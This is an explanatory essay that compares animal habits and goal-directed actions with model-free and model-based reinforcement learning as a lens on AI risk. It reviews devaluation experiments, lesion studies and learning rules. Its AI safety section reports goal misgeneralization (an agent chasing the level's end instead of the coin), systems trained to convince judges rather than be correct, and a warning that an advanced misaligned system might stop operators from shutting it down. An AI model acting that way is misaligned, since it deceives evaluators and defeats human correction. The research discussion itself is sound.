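# Habitual and goal-directed control in animals as an analogy for AI risk

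## What do habits in rats have to do with AI risk?

Psychologists divide the learned actions of animals into two kinds. An animal performs a goal-directed action because it expects the action to produce a certain outcome and currently wants that outcome. A habit is a learned response that a familiar situation triggers, whether or not the animal still wants the outcome. Engineers who build learning machines make what looks like much the same distinction between systems that predict the results of their actions and systems that use responses stored from earlier training. If the two distinctions match, then what psychologists know about how each kind of control fails in animals may help us work out which kind of AI system does more harm once it has learned to pursue the wrong thing.

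*A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior* (Perez and Dickinson, 2019) describes a 1981 experiment by Adams and Dickinson. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food pellet, sugar or grain, and got the other kind free. The experimenters then removed the lever and made some of the rats ill after they ate the pellets they had worked for, until they would no longer eat them. Other rats fell ill after eating the free pellets instead. When the lever came back, the first group pressed it less than the second. No food arrived during the test, so the rats could not have found out by pressing that the lever now led to something unpleasant. Those in the first group seem to have combined two things they had learned separately, that the lever brings these pellets and that these pellets make them sick.

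The other rat comes from *Stimulus control of habits*, in which rats learned to press one of two levers, depending on a signal, for sucrose pellets. Some of them then received lithium chloride, which causes nausea, and came to eat significantly fewer pellets than rats given ordinary salt. When the levers were returned with no food available, the rats that had been made sick pressed as much as the others, even though they were less willing to eat the pellets they had learned to press for. They also still chose the lever that went with the signal, so they had not forgotten the task.

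Perez and Dickinson analyse goal-directed action as the product of a belief that the action causes an outcome and a desire for that outcome. If the animal loses either one, the action should stop. Illness or a full stomach can remove the desire. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice with limited training pressed less for a flavoured drink after 45 minutes of free access to it than after free access to another flavour. A habit depends on neither belief nor desire at the moment of action. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) write in *The evaluation of devaluation* that habits can form when people repeat an action in a stable setting, and that they spare people the mental work of planning. However, a habitual action may continue after it stops being useful.

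Psychologists use the word "habit" more narrowly than most people do. A commuter who takes the 8.15 every morning because it is the fastest train, and who would switch if the timetable changed, has no habit in their sense. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) points out that the same action can come from habitual control, goal-directed control or both together. Because regular behaviour alone doesn't show which is at work, experimenters have to change the value of the outcome and see whether the behaviour changes.

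### Reinforcement learning, with and without a model

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. A state is the situation the system is in, such as a position in a maze, and an action is something it can do there. A reward is a number the system receives as it acts, and its task is to collect as much reward as possible over time. A policy is the rule the system uses to pick an action in each state. It may be a table of responses or involve a long calculation. Value is the total reward the system can expect from some point onward. An empty corridor yields no reward, but it has a high value if it leads to food.

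Some systems also have a world model, meaning knowledge of which states follow from which actions. Model-based control uses that knowledge to predict and compare the outcomes of the available actions, which is what "planning" means in this field. Model-free control selects actions without predicting their outcomes, using stored values or response strengths learned from past experience. A stored value of this kind, called a cached value, records how good an action has been but not which outcome made it good.

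For example, a program in a small maze can turn left or right at the first fork, and each way leads to a second fork. If it goes left first, it can then get 1 pellet by turning left or 5 by turning right. If it goes right first, it can get 2 pellets by turning left or 4 by turning right. After many runs, both a model-based and a model-free program go left and then right to collect 5 pellets, so nobody watching could tell them apart.

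The experimenter then empties the box that held 5 pellets and places each program in front of it, so that the program sees the empty box without having run the maze. The model-based program changes one entry in its knowledge, compares the four routes again and finds that the best one is now to turn right twice, which leads to 4 pellets. It takes that route on its next run.

The model-free program has stored a 5 for turning left at the first fork and a 4 for turning right, and the sight of an empty box changes neither number, because it did not get there by turning. It has to run the maze and be disappointed. A common learning rule moves each stored number part of the way towards what came next:

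new value = old value + α × (what followed − old value)

Here α sets the speed of learning, and "what followed" is the reward just received plus the best stored value at the next fork. Let α be one half. On the first run the program goes left, then right, and finds nothing, so the stored value of that last turn drops from 5 to 2.5. The value of turning left at the first fork is still 5, because the program updated it before reaching the box. On the second run that value falls halfway towards 2.5, to 3.75, which is below the 4 stored for turning right. The program therefore turns right at the first fork on the third run. Two wasted trips matter little in a maze this small, but in a longer one the lower value has to pass back through more forks, and the program may keep heading for the empty box for many runs.

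The rat that stopped pressing behaved like the program with a model, and the rat that kept pressing behaved like the program with cached values. Researchers commonly model goal-directed control as model-based and habit as model-free. Some newer accounts dispute that habit is model-free and tie it to repetition alone, as *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* notes.

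### Learning the wrong goal

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls an AI model misaligned when it acquires goals that conflict with its developers' intentions. This can happen when developers reward the wrong thing. In one experiment the report cites, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human judges that they were right, without making them right more often. A system can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. In this case, called goal misgeneralization, the trained system stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal its designers did not intend.

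The standard example is a simple video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but it ran to the right-hand end and mostly ignored the coin. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward during training, and the agent had learned the one that was apparently easier to learn. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), from which Langosco and colleagues took the term, replicates this result.

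This differs from ordinary failure because the agent acts competently. An agent that falls into the first pit in an unfamiliar level has also failed to generalize, but it is not pursuing anything. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) recounts that Paul Christiano made this distinction in 2018, calling incompetent failure benign and the capable pursuit of an unintended objective malign.

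Langosco and colleagues turn the distinction into a formal test. Let R be the reward the designers intended and τ the path of states and actions that the agent produces in the new setting. There are two rival explanations of τ. On one, the agent is optimizing some reward function or other; on the other, it is a "device", a fixed policy that is not optimizing anything. Averaging over all candidate reward functions, each weighted by its prior probability η, gives the probability of the path under the first explanation, and averaging over candidate devices d gives it under the second:

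p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d)

The agent's goal has misgeneralized if, in the new setting, the agent earns little of the intended reward but its behaviour looks more like the pursuit of some goal than like a fixed routine, meaning that p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average.

This definition is based only on behaviour and doesn't require the agent to represent a goal or predict an outcome. The coin agent was a neural network trained by a model-free method, with no built-in planner. So "goal" in "goal misgeneralization" means less than it does in "goal-directed action", where it means an outcome that the animal expects and wants. An agent could act entirely from habit, in the psychologists' sense, and still count as having misgeneralized its goal.

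The other feature is the standard that makes the behavior an error. The rat that keeps pressing is wrong by its own standard, because it no longer wants the pellets, while the coin agent is wrong by the standard of the people who trained it. An agent can make one kind of error without the other. A planner with a goal its designers never intended would pass the rat's test, because it would drop any action that stopped serving that goal, but the goal would still be wrong. Sensitivity to outcomes shows that an agent's actions follow its goals, but it doesn't show whether those goals are good.

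### From a textbook to AI safety

The psychology chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, the field's standard textbook, compares habit to model-free learning and goal-directed behaviour to model-based learning. Adam Shimi discusses the comparison in *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* (2020). It interested Shimi because "goal-directed" was already a debated and vague term in AI safety.

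The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah had used it in a series of posts on value learning. Shah compared two programs that play tic-tac-toe. One examines the board and the rules and searches for the best move. The other looks up its move in a table that covers every position. They play identically, but only the first seems to have a goal. Shah suggested that an agent is goal-directed when an observer could predict its behaviour in new circumstances by working out what would best achieve some goal. If the rules changed so that three in a row lost the game, the searching program would immediately play differently, while the program using the table would keep completing rows.

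Shah had argued that a useful agent, possibly even a superintelligent one, need not be goal-directed, and Shimi understood the wider argument to be that goal-directedness causes most of the problems in AI safety. If both claims held, engineers might avoid much of the danger by building agents that are not goal-directed. If "goal-directed" simply meant "model-based", they would know that these were the model-free agents.

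Shimi found the fit close but imperfect. The program with the table resembles a habit only if it learned its table from play, or at least has a table suited to the game. Nothing in animal learning corresponds to a table that a programmer filled with arbitrary moves, or to Shah's other examples of agents without goals, such as a robot that constantly twitches or an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with the letter A. Habits do adapt to the world, though more slowly than goal-directed behavior and by a different route. One commenter on the post objected that powerful model-free systems also seem fairly goal-directed. Shimi concluded that the two notions were linked, but left open whether they were the same and whether the link would help safety research.

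Researchers have since begun to borrow the experiments as well as the vocabulary. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) outlines a version of the test used on rats for an AI agent, though the aim is to compare theories of compulsive behaviour in people rather than to measure risk.

### The question in three parts

Suppose an AI system has learned the wrong goal. Is it more dangerous as a planner, which selects actions by predicting their consequences, or as a habit-driven system, which maps situations to actions without predicting anything? A system counts as a planner whether engineers built in its ability to predict or it acquired that ability in training. Both labels describe pure cases, and a real system may well mix the two.

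"More dangerous" combines at least three things: how often such a system goes wrong, how far the damage reaches when it does, and how easily people can correct it. A system that makes small, easily fixed mistakes every day may be safer than one that makes a single mistake whose damage is widespread and hard to correct.

The rat acting from habit suggests one worry about habit-driven systems, which is that they keep making a response after the reason for it has gone. Planners adjust to such changes, but they depend on a world model that may be wrong. Langosco and colleagues name two conditions that must hold before goal misgeneralization, in which an agent pursues the wrong goal, can occur. Training must be varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills, and some proxy must correlate with the intended goal during training but diverge from it afterwards. Neither condition involves planning,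 so it takes further argument or evidence to show that habit-driven systems or planners meet them more often.

Langosco and colleagues see a capable agent with a wrong goal as especially dangerous because it can use its skills to bring about arbitrarily bad states of the world, whereas an incompetent agent risks only accidents. But competence and planning are different properties. The coin agent was competent enough to cross the whole level, though its makers had not built a planner into it. The coin example cannot show how much more damage an agent with a wrong goal could do if it could also foresee consequences.

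Correction may be the hardest of the three to judge. The rat that stopped pressing the lever had only to learn that the pellets made it ill, and needed no new experience with the lever. In a later test, where pressing produced pellets again, the rats that had kept pressing did press less than rats that had never been sick. Going by the rats alone, a planner looks easier to correct. But a planning AI system can also predict its operator's attempts to correct it, and Langosco and colleagues warn that a highly advanced system with a misaligned goal might prevent its operators from shutting it down. A habit-driven system would not anticipate the correction, although it might need a great deal of retraining.

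## How does an experimenter tell a habit from a goal-directed action?

The rat that stopped pressing its lever and the rat that kept pressing went through much the same experiment. A rat might keep pressing out of habit, or because it never came to dislike the food. If experimenters mistake the second case for the first, some of what psychologists believe about habits may really be about something else. Most steps in the procedure are meant to rule out mistakes like this.

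### Outcome devaluation, step by step

*Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* (Vandaele, Pribut and Janak, 2017) used a task in which a lever slides into the rat's chamber. After the rat presses it five times, the lever retracts as a grain pellet or 0.1 ml of sugar water is delivered. The next trial begins a minute later, and each session has 30 trials.

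Once the rats press reliably, the experimenters make the reward worthless. Vandaele and colleagues did this in the rats' home cages with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, over two rounds of two days. On the first day of each round, the "paired" rats had the reward for ten minutes and the "unpaired" rats had nothing, then every rat received an injection. On the second day, the unpaired rats had the reward for ten minutes, and no rat was injected. Both groups therefore had the same access to the reward and the same number of injections, but only the paired rats fell ill straight after eating it. Without the unpaired group, a drop in pressing might mean only that rats that have recently been ill are weak or have lost their appetite in general.

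The lever has to be absent while this happens, because a rat that pressed, ate and then felt sick could learn to press less without knowing anything about pellets. The maze program with stored values learned to avoid the empty box in the same way, after two wasted trips. Removing the lever creates another risk, that a rat may refuse pellets in its home cage but still eat them in the chamber. Vandaele and colleagues therefore put the reward in the chamber's food tray for five minutes before the test, to see whether the rats would leave it uneaten. Hu, Fujimaki and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, induced sickness in the chamber itself in four of the five rounds, with the levers withdrawn.

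The gentler method, satiety, is to let the rat eat as much of the reward as it likes for an hour just before the test. A full rat may press less for any reward, so in the experiments by Vandaele and colleagues each rat took the test twice, once after filling up on the reward it had worked for and once after filling up on a different one. Only a difference in pressing between the two tests counts as an effect of devaluation.

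In the extinction test, the rat gets the lever back, but pressing it produces no pellets. If pressing still produced them, a rat acting purely from habit could learn from the disliked pellets to press less, and the experimenter would mistake it for a goal-directed one. Rats also tend to press less when food stops coming, whether or not they still like it, so the experimenter has to compare them with a control group that is also tested without food.

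As a last step, some experimenters turn the food back on to check that the sickness put the animals off it. In *Stimulus control of habits*, the rats that had kept pressing in the extinction test now pressed less and left pellets they had earned uneaten, which showed that the sickness had worked. Without this evidence, their earlier persistence might have meant only that they didn't mind the pellets much.

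### Contingency degradation

In Perez and Dickinson's account, a goal-directed action depends on a desire for the outcome and a belief that the action causes it. Outcome devaluation removes the desire. Contingency degradation undermines the belief without making the food less attractive. The experimenter keeps rewarding the action but also gives the reward when the animal has done nothing.

Psychologists often measure contingency as the difference between two probabilities:

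ΔP = P(reward | action) − P(reward | no action)

Suppose a rat has a 10% chance of a pellet in any second in which it presses and no chance in any other second. ΔP is then 0.1. If the experimenter also delivers free pellets in 10% of the seconds without a press, ΔP falls to zero. Food follows a press as often as before, but the rat would get as much by sitting still. A goal-directed rat should press less, while a rat with a habit should keep pressing as before.

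Vandaele and colleagues gave their rats a short extinction test, then three days on which a free reward also arrived in each pause between trials, and then a second extinction test to see whether pressing had dropped. Rats that worked for pellets pressed less after filling up on pellets, even after 43 sessions of training, so by that test they were goal-directed. But neither free pellets nor sickness reduced their pressing, so by those tests they had a habit. The groups were small, with only five rats per reward in the longest satiety experiment, and Vandaele and colleagues did not explain the inconsistency. It suggests that whether an action counts as a habit may depend partly on which test the experimenter chooses.

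### What turns an action into a habit

The best-known cause of habits is practice. Adams reported in 1982 that rats lost their sensitivity to devaluation after long training, and Dickinson developed a theory of this change in 1985. *Coordination of Actions and Habits in the Medial Prefrontal Cortex of Rats* (2003) reports the same change in normal rats, but rats with damage to one part of the frontal cortex were insensitive to devaluation even after limited training.

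The amount of practice needed to form a habit varies widely. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) compares two procedures from the same laboratory. Thrailkill and Bouton found a habit after about 360 pairings of response and reward when rats could press for food throughout a long session. Rats that could earn food only during a 30-second tone were still goal-directed after 66 sessions and about 1,054 pairings.

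How soon a habit forms also depends on the rule by which presses earn food. On a ratio schedule, food depends on the number of presses, say one pellet for every 20 presses on average. On an interval schedule, a pellet becomes available after a certain time, say a minute on average, and the next press collects it. Interval schedules generally produce habits sooner. The mice in *The Effect of Ratio and Interval Training on Pavlovian-Instrumental Transfer in Mice* worked up to schedules with these averages, and only those on the interval schedule formed habits.

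Dickinson proposes that an animal stays goal-directed as long as it experiences a link between how fast it works and how much it gets. A rat on the ratio schedule that speeds up from 20 presses a minute to 40 gets two pellets a minute instead of one. On the interval schedule, it gets about one pellet a minute at either speed. The same explanation applies to long training, because a practised rat presses at a steady rate and seldom finds out what another rate would bring.

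If that is right, ratio schedules might protect an action from becoming a habit almost indefinitely, but the evidence conflicts. Adams found that rats on ratio schedules could become insensitive to devaluation with long training, while Garr and colleagues (2021) found that such rats remained goal-directed. Bouton notes that surprisingly few experiments have tested whether habits form during long practice because the link between effort and reward weakens.

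Experiments with tones give some reason to doubt that habits form because the link between pressing and food weakens. A tone that signals when pressing can produce food should preserve that link, since the rat presses and eats during the tone and does little of either outside it. That might explain why 1,054 pairings were not enough to form a habit. But Thrailkill and colleagues then produced a habit with the same 30-second tone by changing how reliably rats earned food during it. In the original procedure, about half the tones ended before the rat had earned anything. In the new one, the rat earned at least one pellet during every tone. The experimenters kept the total number of rewarded presses the same for both groups, but only the rats with the reliable tone formed a habit. The result was the same with six-second tones.

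Bouton's explanation is that animals attend less to what they are doing once the result is certain. This fits an older theory of learning, the Pearce-Hall model, in which animals attend to a signal only while its consequences are uncertain. But when the signal was the lever itself sliding into the chamber, habits formed whether pressing it was rewarded every time or half the time, and Bouton can't fully explain the difference.

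A second experiment in *Stimulus control of habits* provides strong evidence that a signal's reliability affects whether pressing is habitual. As before, each of two signals had its own lever, but in the last three training sessions, pressing produced pellets on only half of one signal's appearances. After the pellets had made them sick, the rats pressed less on the lever for the unreliable signal but kept pressing the lever for the reliable one. Confusion or a lingering taste for the pellets is unlikely to explain the continued pressing, because the same rats pressed less for the same pellets on the unreliable signal's lever.

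How often the reward comes also affects whether a habit forms. Hu and colleagues trained rats on two levers that appeared in turn, each with its own reward. Rats that could earn a reward every 15 seconds on average formed habits, while rats that could earn one every 90 seconds stayed goal-directed. But the first group had also earned more rewards in total, about 1,400 against 470. Hu and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with the totals swapped, using short periods on the 15-second schedule and long ones on the 90-second schedule, and both groups were goal-directed. So neither frequent rewards nor a large total was enough on its own to produce a habit.

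An earlier experiment with a single lever found nearly the reverse. After moderate training, rats on the richer schedule were goal-directed and those on the leaner one were not, but after prolonged training the rats on the leaner schedule became goal-directed too. Choice also seems to matter. Hu and colleagues describe rats that stayed goal-directed through extensive training when two levers with different rewards were available at once, whereas rats that had one lever and received the other reward without pressing for it formed a habit.

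A habit can be reversed. Perez and Dickinson assume in their model that habit learning erases an action's capacity to be goal-directed. Bouton disputes this, because rats with a habit became sensitive to devaluation again after unexpected rewards or a change of surroundings. Steinfeld (2019), in *Contextual Control Of Instrumental Actions And Habits Following Retroactive Interference*, found that taking a rat out of the place where it had formed the habit was enough to restore this sensitivity, even if the rat did not return to where it had first learned the action. Bouton concludes that a habit suppresses goal-directed control in a particular setting without destroying it.

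### Do people form habits in the laboratory?

Tricomi and colleagues (2009) seemed to show that extensive training produces habits in people, as it does in rats. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, call it the only published experiment to have done so. The 31 participants saw abstract patterns on a screen, each paired with a particular key and snack, and could press as often as they liked. One group trained for one day and the other for three. All of them then ate one of the two snacks until they no longer wanted it, and went back to the task with no snacks on offer. The one-day group pressed less for the snack they were full of, but the three-day group kept pressing for it.

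De Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce such an effect and failed each time. In one experiment, people pressed foot pedals to avoid mild electric shocks to their wrists. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist to see who would keep pressing the pedal for that side. Another experiment used a loud noise instead of shocks. In the last two, they tried to repeat Tricomi's study as closely as possible. The three-day group averaged about 8,600 presses in the first of these and 11,400 in the second, compared with about 1,900 and 2,100 for the one-day group. But in both studies, both groups pressed less for the snack they had filled up on, and the extra training made no detectable difference.

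In one small discrepancy between the studies, De Wit and colleagues reminded people at the start of every day that they could stop pressing if they wanted no more snacks, whereas Tricomi and colleagues told them only on the first day. Tricomi's one-day group had therefore heard the instruction on the day of the test, and the three-day group had heard it two days earlier. De Wit and colleagues suspect this is a minor detail, but it could in principle have produced the original result without any habit.

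Four laboratories then repeated the study with more than 300 people and a preregistered analysis plan. Pool, Gera and colleagues report in *Determining the effects of training duration* that the amount of training made no significant difference to the effect of devaluation at any site. When they combined their results with the earlier ones, devaluation reduced pressing by a standardised 0.54 after moderate training and 0.41 after extensive training, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Gera and colleagues again found no effect of training when 123 people did the task in a brain scanner. Tricomi's participants had also been scanned, so any stress from scanning, which may encourage habits, does not readily explain the different results.

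So far this looks like a straightforward failure to replicate. But Pool and colleagues then looked at individuals, using an index of how far each person had adjusted:

index = (change in pressing for the valued reward) − (change in pressing for the devalued reward)

If someone presses three times a second for each snack during training, and in the test keeps that rate for the valued snack but slows to once every two seconds for the other, her index is 0 − (−2.5), or 2.5. If neither rate changes, her index is zero, which Pool and colleagues took as a sign of habit. A statistical search for subgroups suggested that most people in both training groups were near zero, and that a minority who adjusted a great deal had produced the average effect. Gera and colleagues found much the same. Both teams proposed that one day of the task is enough to create a habit in most people, so two more days of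 training would add little. In an exploratory analysis, Pool and colleagues also found that people with more anxiety and worry seemed to be habitual from the start, while calmer people became habitual with practice.

### Money in place of food

Vázquez-Millán and colleagues thought that these people still wanted the snack and had no habit. They didn't have to eat what they earned in the test and could collect it at the end to eat later. Some may have cut the meal short because they were embarrassed to eat a lot in a laboratory or wanted to finish quickly. The snack's average rating fell after the meal, but a few people turning against it could have lowered the average while the rest still liked it. It also seemed odd that a habit would reach full strength in a day, since slow growth through repetition is central to the idea of a habit.

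They therefore ran the experiment with money. Of 123 students, 16 were excluded because they failed to learn which pattern went with which reward. Of the remaining 107, 55 trained for one day and 52 for three. Pressing the right key produced a picture of a gold bar or a diamond, and each picture added the same amount to a final payment between €5 and €15. The one-day group completed two blocks of training and the three-day group twelve. Then a message announced a crisis, after which one of the two rewards would take money away. The students rated how pleasant they found each reward and immediately took an extinction test.

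Both groups pressed far less for the reward that now cost them money, with effect sizes above 2, which is very large for psychology. The amount of training made no statistically significant difference. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues had predicted this, but they had also predicted that everyone would fall into a single goal-directed group. The analysis instead found two subgroups again, one of 71 people who adjusted strongly and one of 36 who adjusted less.

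The makeup of these subgroups casts doubt on the idea that people had formed habits within a day. Most of the 36 who adjusted less did still press less for the devalued reward, and on average they adjusted about as much as the "sensitive" people in the earlier studies. The strongly adjusting subgroup also included 40 of the 52 people trained for three days, compared with 31 of the 55 trained for one day. If practice had been building habits, longer training should have made people less sensitive, not more. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suggest that people who knew the task better were less confused by the announcement.

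The ratings support the same conclusion. People who adjusted less rated the devalued reward as more pleasant, which is strange for something that loses them money unless they had misunderstood the message. Across the whole sample, the gap between ratings of the two rewards correlated with the index at 0.32. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues then reanalysed the earlier data from Pool and colleagues and from Gera and colleagues. In both sets, people whose liking for the devalued snack had dropped less, relative to the other snack, also changed their pressing less, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.28 respectively. How far their hunger had dropped made no difference, so it seems that people can be full and still want a particular snack.

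They also found a flaw in the index. Someone who pressed only once every five seconds during training, and then stopped pressing for the devalued reward completely, would score 0.2, close to the zero scored by someone whose pressing didn't change. Some people in the new data never pressed for the devalued reward in the test, yet the analysis had put them in the "insensitive" group. The link with anxiety and worry did not reappear either.

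This is good evidence against the claim that the task gives most people a habit in a day, but weaker evidence that everyone who kept pressing was pursuing the reward. The analyses of liking were not part of the registered plan, and correlations between 0.2 and 0.32 leave most of the differences between people unexplained. No group in the new experiment went through the old satiety procedure, so money, written instructions and a stronger devaluation all changed at once. Written instructions might encourage people to think about what they are doing, though Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reply that other experiments with explicit instructions have detected habits. All participants were undergraduates.

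Researchers still use the outcome devaluation test to classify individuals as habitual or goal-directed. *Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control* uses patterns of brain activity during training to predict which of 199 people the test would later classify as habitual. If some of the people classified as habitual kept responding because they still wanted the outcome, the brain activity may predict something other than habit.

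### Other reasons to keep responding

A subject that keeps responding after devaluation may have a habit, but there are at least three other possible explanations: it may still want the outcome, it may want something else that responding brings, or it may not have understood that the outcome has lost its value.

Smokers are an example of people who still want the outcome after devaluation. Hogarth and Chase let smokers have their fill of tobacco and found that they kept responding at a high rate to signals for it. As Vázquez-Millán and colleagues point out, smokers know that satiety is temporary and that they will want a cigarette later. Eder and Dignath's work supports this reading, since devaluation had less effect when people could take the food home. Something similar may explain an older finding that people under stress kept responding for food after eating their fill of it. When another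 team made the food taste unpleasant instead, both stressed and unstressed people rejected it. To avoid mistaking a remaining desire for a habit, an experimenter can make the outcome unpleasant and ask each subject, rather than the group, how much they still want it. With animals, restoring the food after the extinction test serves a similar purpose.

Other goals are harder to exclude because the experimenter may not have thought of them. People may press because they are bored, or because they believe a high total will make them look good. They are then acting for an outcome, but not the one the experimenter devalued. Misunderstanding is easier to catch, at least in people, because the experimenter can ask them about the rules before the test starts. Outcome devaluation is also possible in machines, and all three explanations need the same attention there.

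These difficulties reflect a weakness in the logic of the test. *Stimulus control of habits* argues that the experimenter infers a habit because devaluation made no difference, which can happen for many reasons. The animal may be confused, or something may have damaged its capacity for goal-directed control. The rats with frontal damage, for example, kept pressing even though their limited training had given them little time to form a habit. De Wit and colleagues raise the same doubt about people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who often do badly on these tests. These people may have unusually strong habits, or they may have ordinary habits and trouble acting on their goals. Positive evidence for a habit is better, such as the rats' choice of the right lever for each signal, which shows that the signal was controlling a particular response.

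Stopping is also ambiguous, because a person may have a strong habit and override it. Hardwick and colleagues taught people four responses to four signals, over either one session or four days, and then swapped two of the responses. The people with more practice gave the old response by mistake more often, but only when they had very little time to prepare. With more time, the difference disappeared. The tests with snacks and money didn't limit preparation time, so even if people had formed habits, they could easily have overridden them.

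Time pressure isn't a complete answer, however. De Wit and colleagues added a fast test to their last experiment, in which each pattern appeared for only 800 milliseconds and people were to respond only for the snack they preferred. Both training groups still made almost no responses for the other snack. A possible explanation, from Du and Haith, is that practice makes the choice of a response more habitual than the decision to respond at all. Hardwick's participants had to replace one response with another, whereas de Wit's only had to withhold a response.

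People's own reports suggest that practice has some effect. De Wit's three-day group were more likely to say that they pressed without having to remember to. In *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task*, repetition again did not increase habitual responding overall, but it made people's actions feel more automatic, and those who felt this more also made more habitual slips. It may take weeks or months of repetition, far longer than most experiments last, before a habit is strong enough to affect what someone does when they have time to think.

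## How do brain circuits and learning algorithms produce the two kinds of control?

Long practice tends to turn a rat's lever pressing into a habit, but much less so when the rat can choose between two levers with different rewards. To explain this, some researchers damage small parts of rats' brains to find out which regions habitual and goal-directed control each need. Others write learning algorithms to work out why an animal would have both kinds of control and when it should rely on each.

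### What brain damage does to habits

The striatum lies deep in the brain, beneath its outer layer, the cortex. The upper part of the striatum includes a dorsomedial region, nearer the middle of the head, and a dorsolateral region, nearer the side. The dorsomedial striatum receives fibres from the medial prefrontal cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe. Tracing work in *Bad habits–good goals?* shows that the dorsolateral striatum receives fibres from the motor cortex, which controls movement. According to *Motivational control of habits*, the caudate nucleus in people and other primates corresponds to the dorsomedial region, and the putamen corresponds to the dorsolateral region.

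Yin, Knowlton and Balleine (2004), in *Lesions of dorsolateral striatum preserve outcome expectancy but disrupt habit formation*, damaged the dorsolateral striatum in some rats and gave others sham surgery. Both groups learned to press a lever for sucrose on an interval schedule, which tends to produce habits. The experimenters then made some rats in each group ill after they ate the sucrose, and these rats came to dislike it about equally with or without brain damage. In the extinction test, those with damage pressed the lever less, while those with intact brains kept pressing even though they no longer wanted the sucrose. In a second experiment, damage to the dorsomedial striatum did not reduce pressing in this way.

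These habits came from the schedule rather than from unusually long practice. Faure, Haberland and colleagues (2005) studied the effect of long practice in *Lesion to the nigrostriatal dopamine system disrupts stimulus-response habit formation*. In some rats, they damaged the pathway that supplies the striatum with dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in learning from reward. They then trained these rats and healthy ones for a long time to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another, in separate sessions. After eating their fill of the food that an action earned, healthy rats pressed the lever as much as before but pulled the chain less. Rats with little dopamine in the striatum did less of both. The difference between the healthy rats' two responses suggests that some movements become habits more readily than others, even with the same amount of practice.

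Damage to the dorsomedial striatum has the opposite effect. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) reviews experiments in which rats with this damage became habitual early in training, as did rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex, a part of the medial prefrontal cortex that connects to the dorsomedial striatum. The prelimbic group are the rats with frontal damage that kept pressing after only limited training. The same experiment included rats with damage to the infralimbic cortex, just below the prelimbic, which stayed goal-directed even after extensive training. Each rat had earned about 500 rewards on one lever and no more than 50 on another, in a different chamber, so the experimenters could compare extensive and limited training in the same animal.

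Damage to the dorsolateral striatum or the infralimbic cortex makes rats adjust to devaluation when healthy rats don't. Confusion could explain why a brain-damaged rat ignores devaluation, but it can't explain this result. These rats still had everything they needed for goal-directed action, and they had lost something that normally overrides it. Other experimenters switched off the infralimbic cortex in rats that already had a habit, and the rats became goal-directed again. This fits Bouton's view that a habit suppresses goal-directed control without destroying it.

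The lesions don't divide the brain neatly between the two kinds of control. Damage to the prelimbic cortex disrupts goal-directed control if it occurs before training but not after, so the region seems necessary for learning what an action leads to but not for using that knowledge later. Dolan and Dayan also point out that the infralimbic cortex has no known direct connection to the dorsolateral striatum, even though habits depend on both. The infralimbic cortex may help determine which kind of control prevails rather than store habits.

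### Tree search and caching

Lesion studies can show that an animal has two ways of choosing an action, but not why it needs both. Daw, Niv and Dayan offered an explanation from reinforcement learning in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005), and it has shaped most later work. They proposed that the circuit involving the prefrontal cortex uses a world model and that the dorsolateral striatum uses cached values. Researchers still dispute whether habits are cached values.

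They began with a simplified version of the usual experiment. A hungry rat can press a lever or put its nose into the food magazine, the tray where pellets arrive. If it presses the lever first, a pellet drops, and it can then enter the magazine and eat. It gets nothing if it enters the magazine first, or if it presses the lever and then doesn't enter the magazine. The rat therefore has to perform two actions in order, and it gets food only after the second.

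A model-based controller learns this layout as a branching tree of situations. To evaluate the lever, it works through the branches: pressing leads to a pellet in the magazine, entering the magazine leads to eating, and eating is worth so much at present. In symbols, if T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, then

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) × max Q(s′, a′)

The sum is over the possible next states, and "max" selects the best action available in each. At the end of each branch, the controller uses the current value of the outcome. Daw, Niv and Dayan call this method tree search.

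A caching controller has no such tree. It stores one cached value for each action in each state and adjusts these values by the maze program's rule, which in standard notation is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward the action has just produced, and γ sets how much later rewards count. The part in square brackets is the prediction error, the difference between how things turned out and what the controller expected. Many neuroscientists think that bursts of activity in dopamine neurons carry this kind of signal, partly because the bursts shift from the reward to whatever predicts it as the animal learns.

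Suppose a rat has practised pressing a lever and entering the food magazine until both actions have a cached value of 1, and the food's value then drops to 0. Let α be 0.5 and γ be 1. On each trial, the rat presses the lever and updates the value of pressing, then enters the magazine and updates the value of entering.

| Trial | Lever after update | Magazine after update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 + 0.5(0 + 1 − 1) = 1 | 1 + 0.5(0 − 1) = 0.5 |
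| 2 | 1 + 0.5(0 + 0.5 − 1) = 0.75 | 0.5 + 0.5(0 − 0.5) = 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.75 + 0.5(0 + 0.25 − 0.75) = 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.5(0 − 0.25) = 0.125 |

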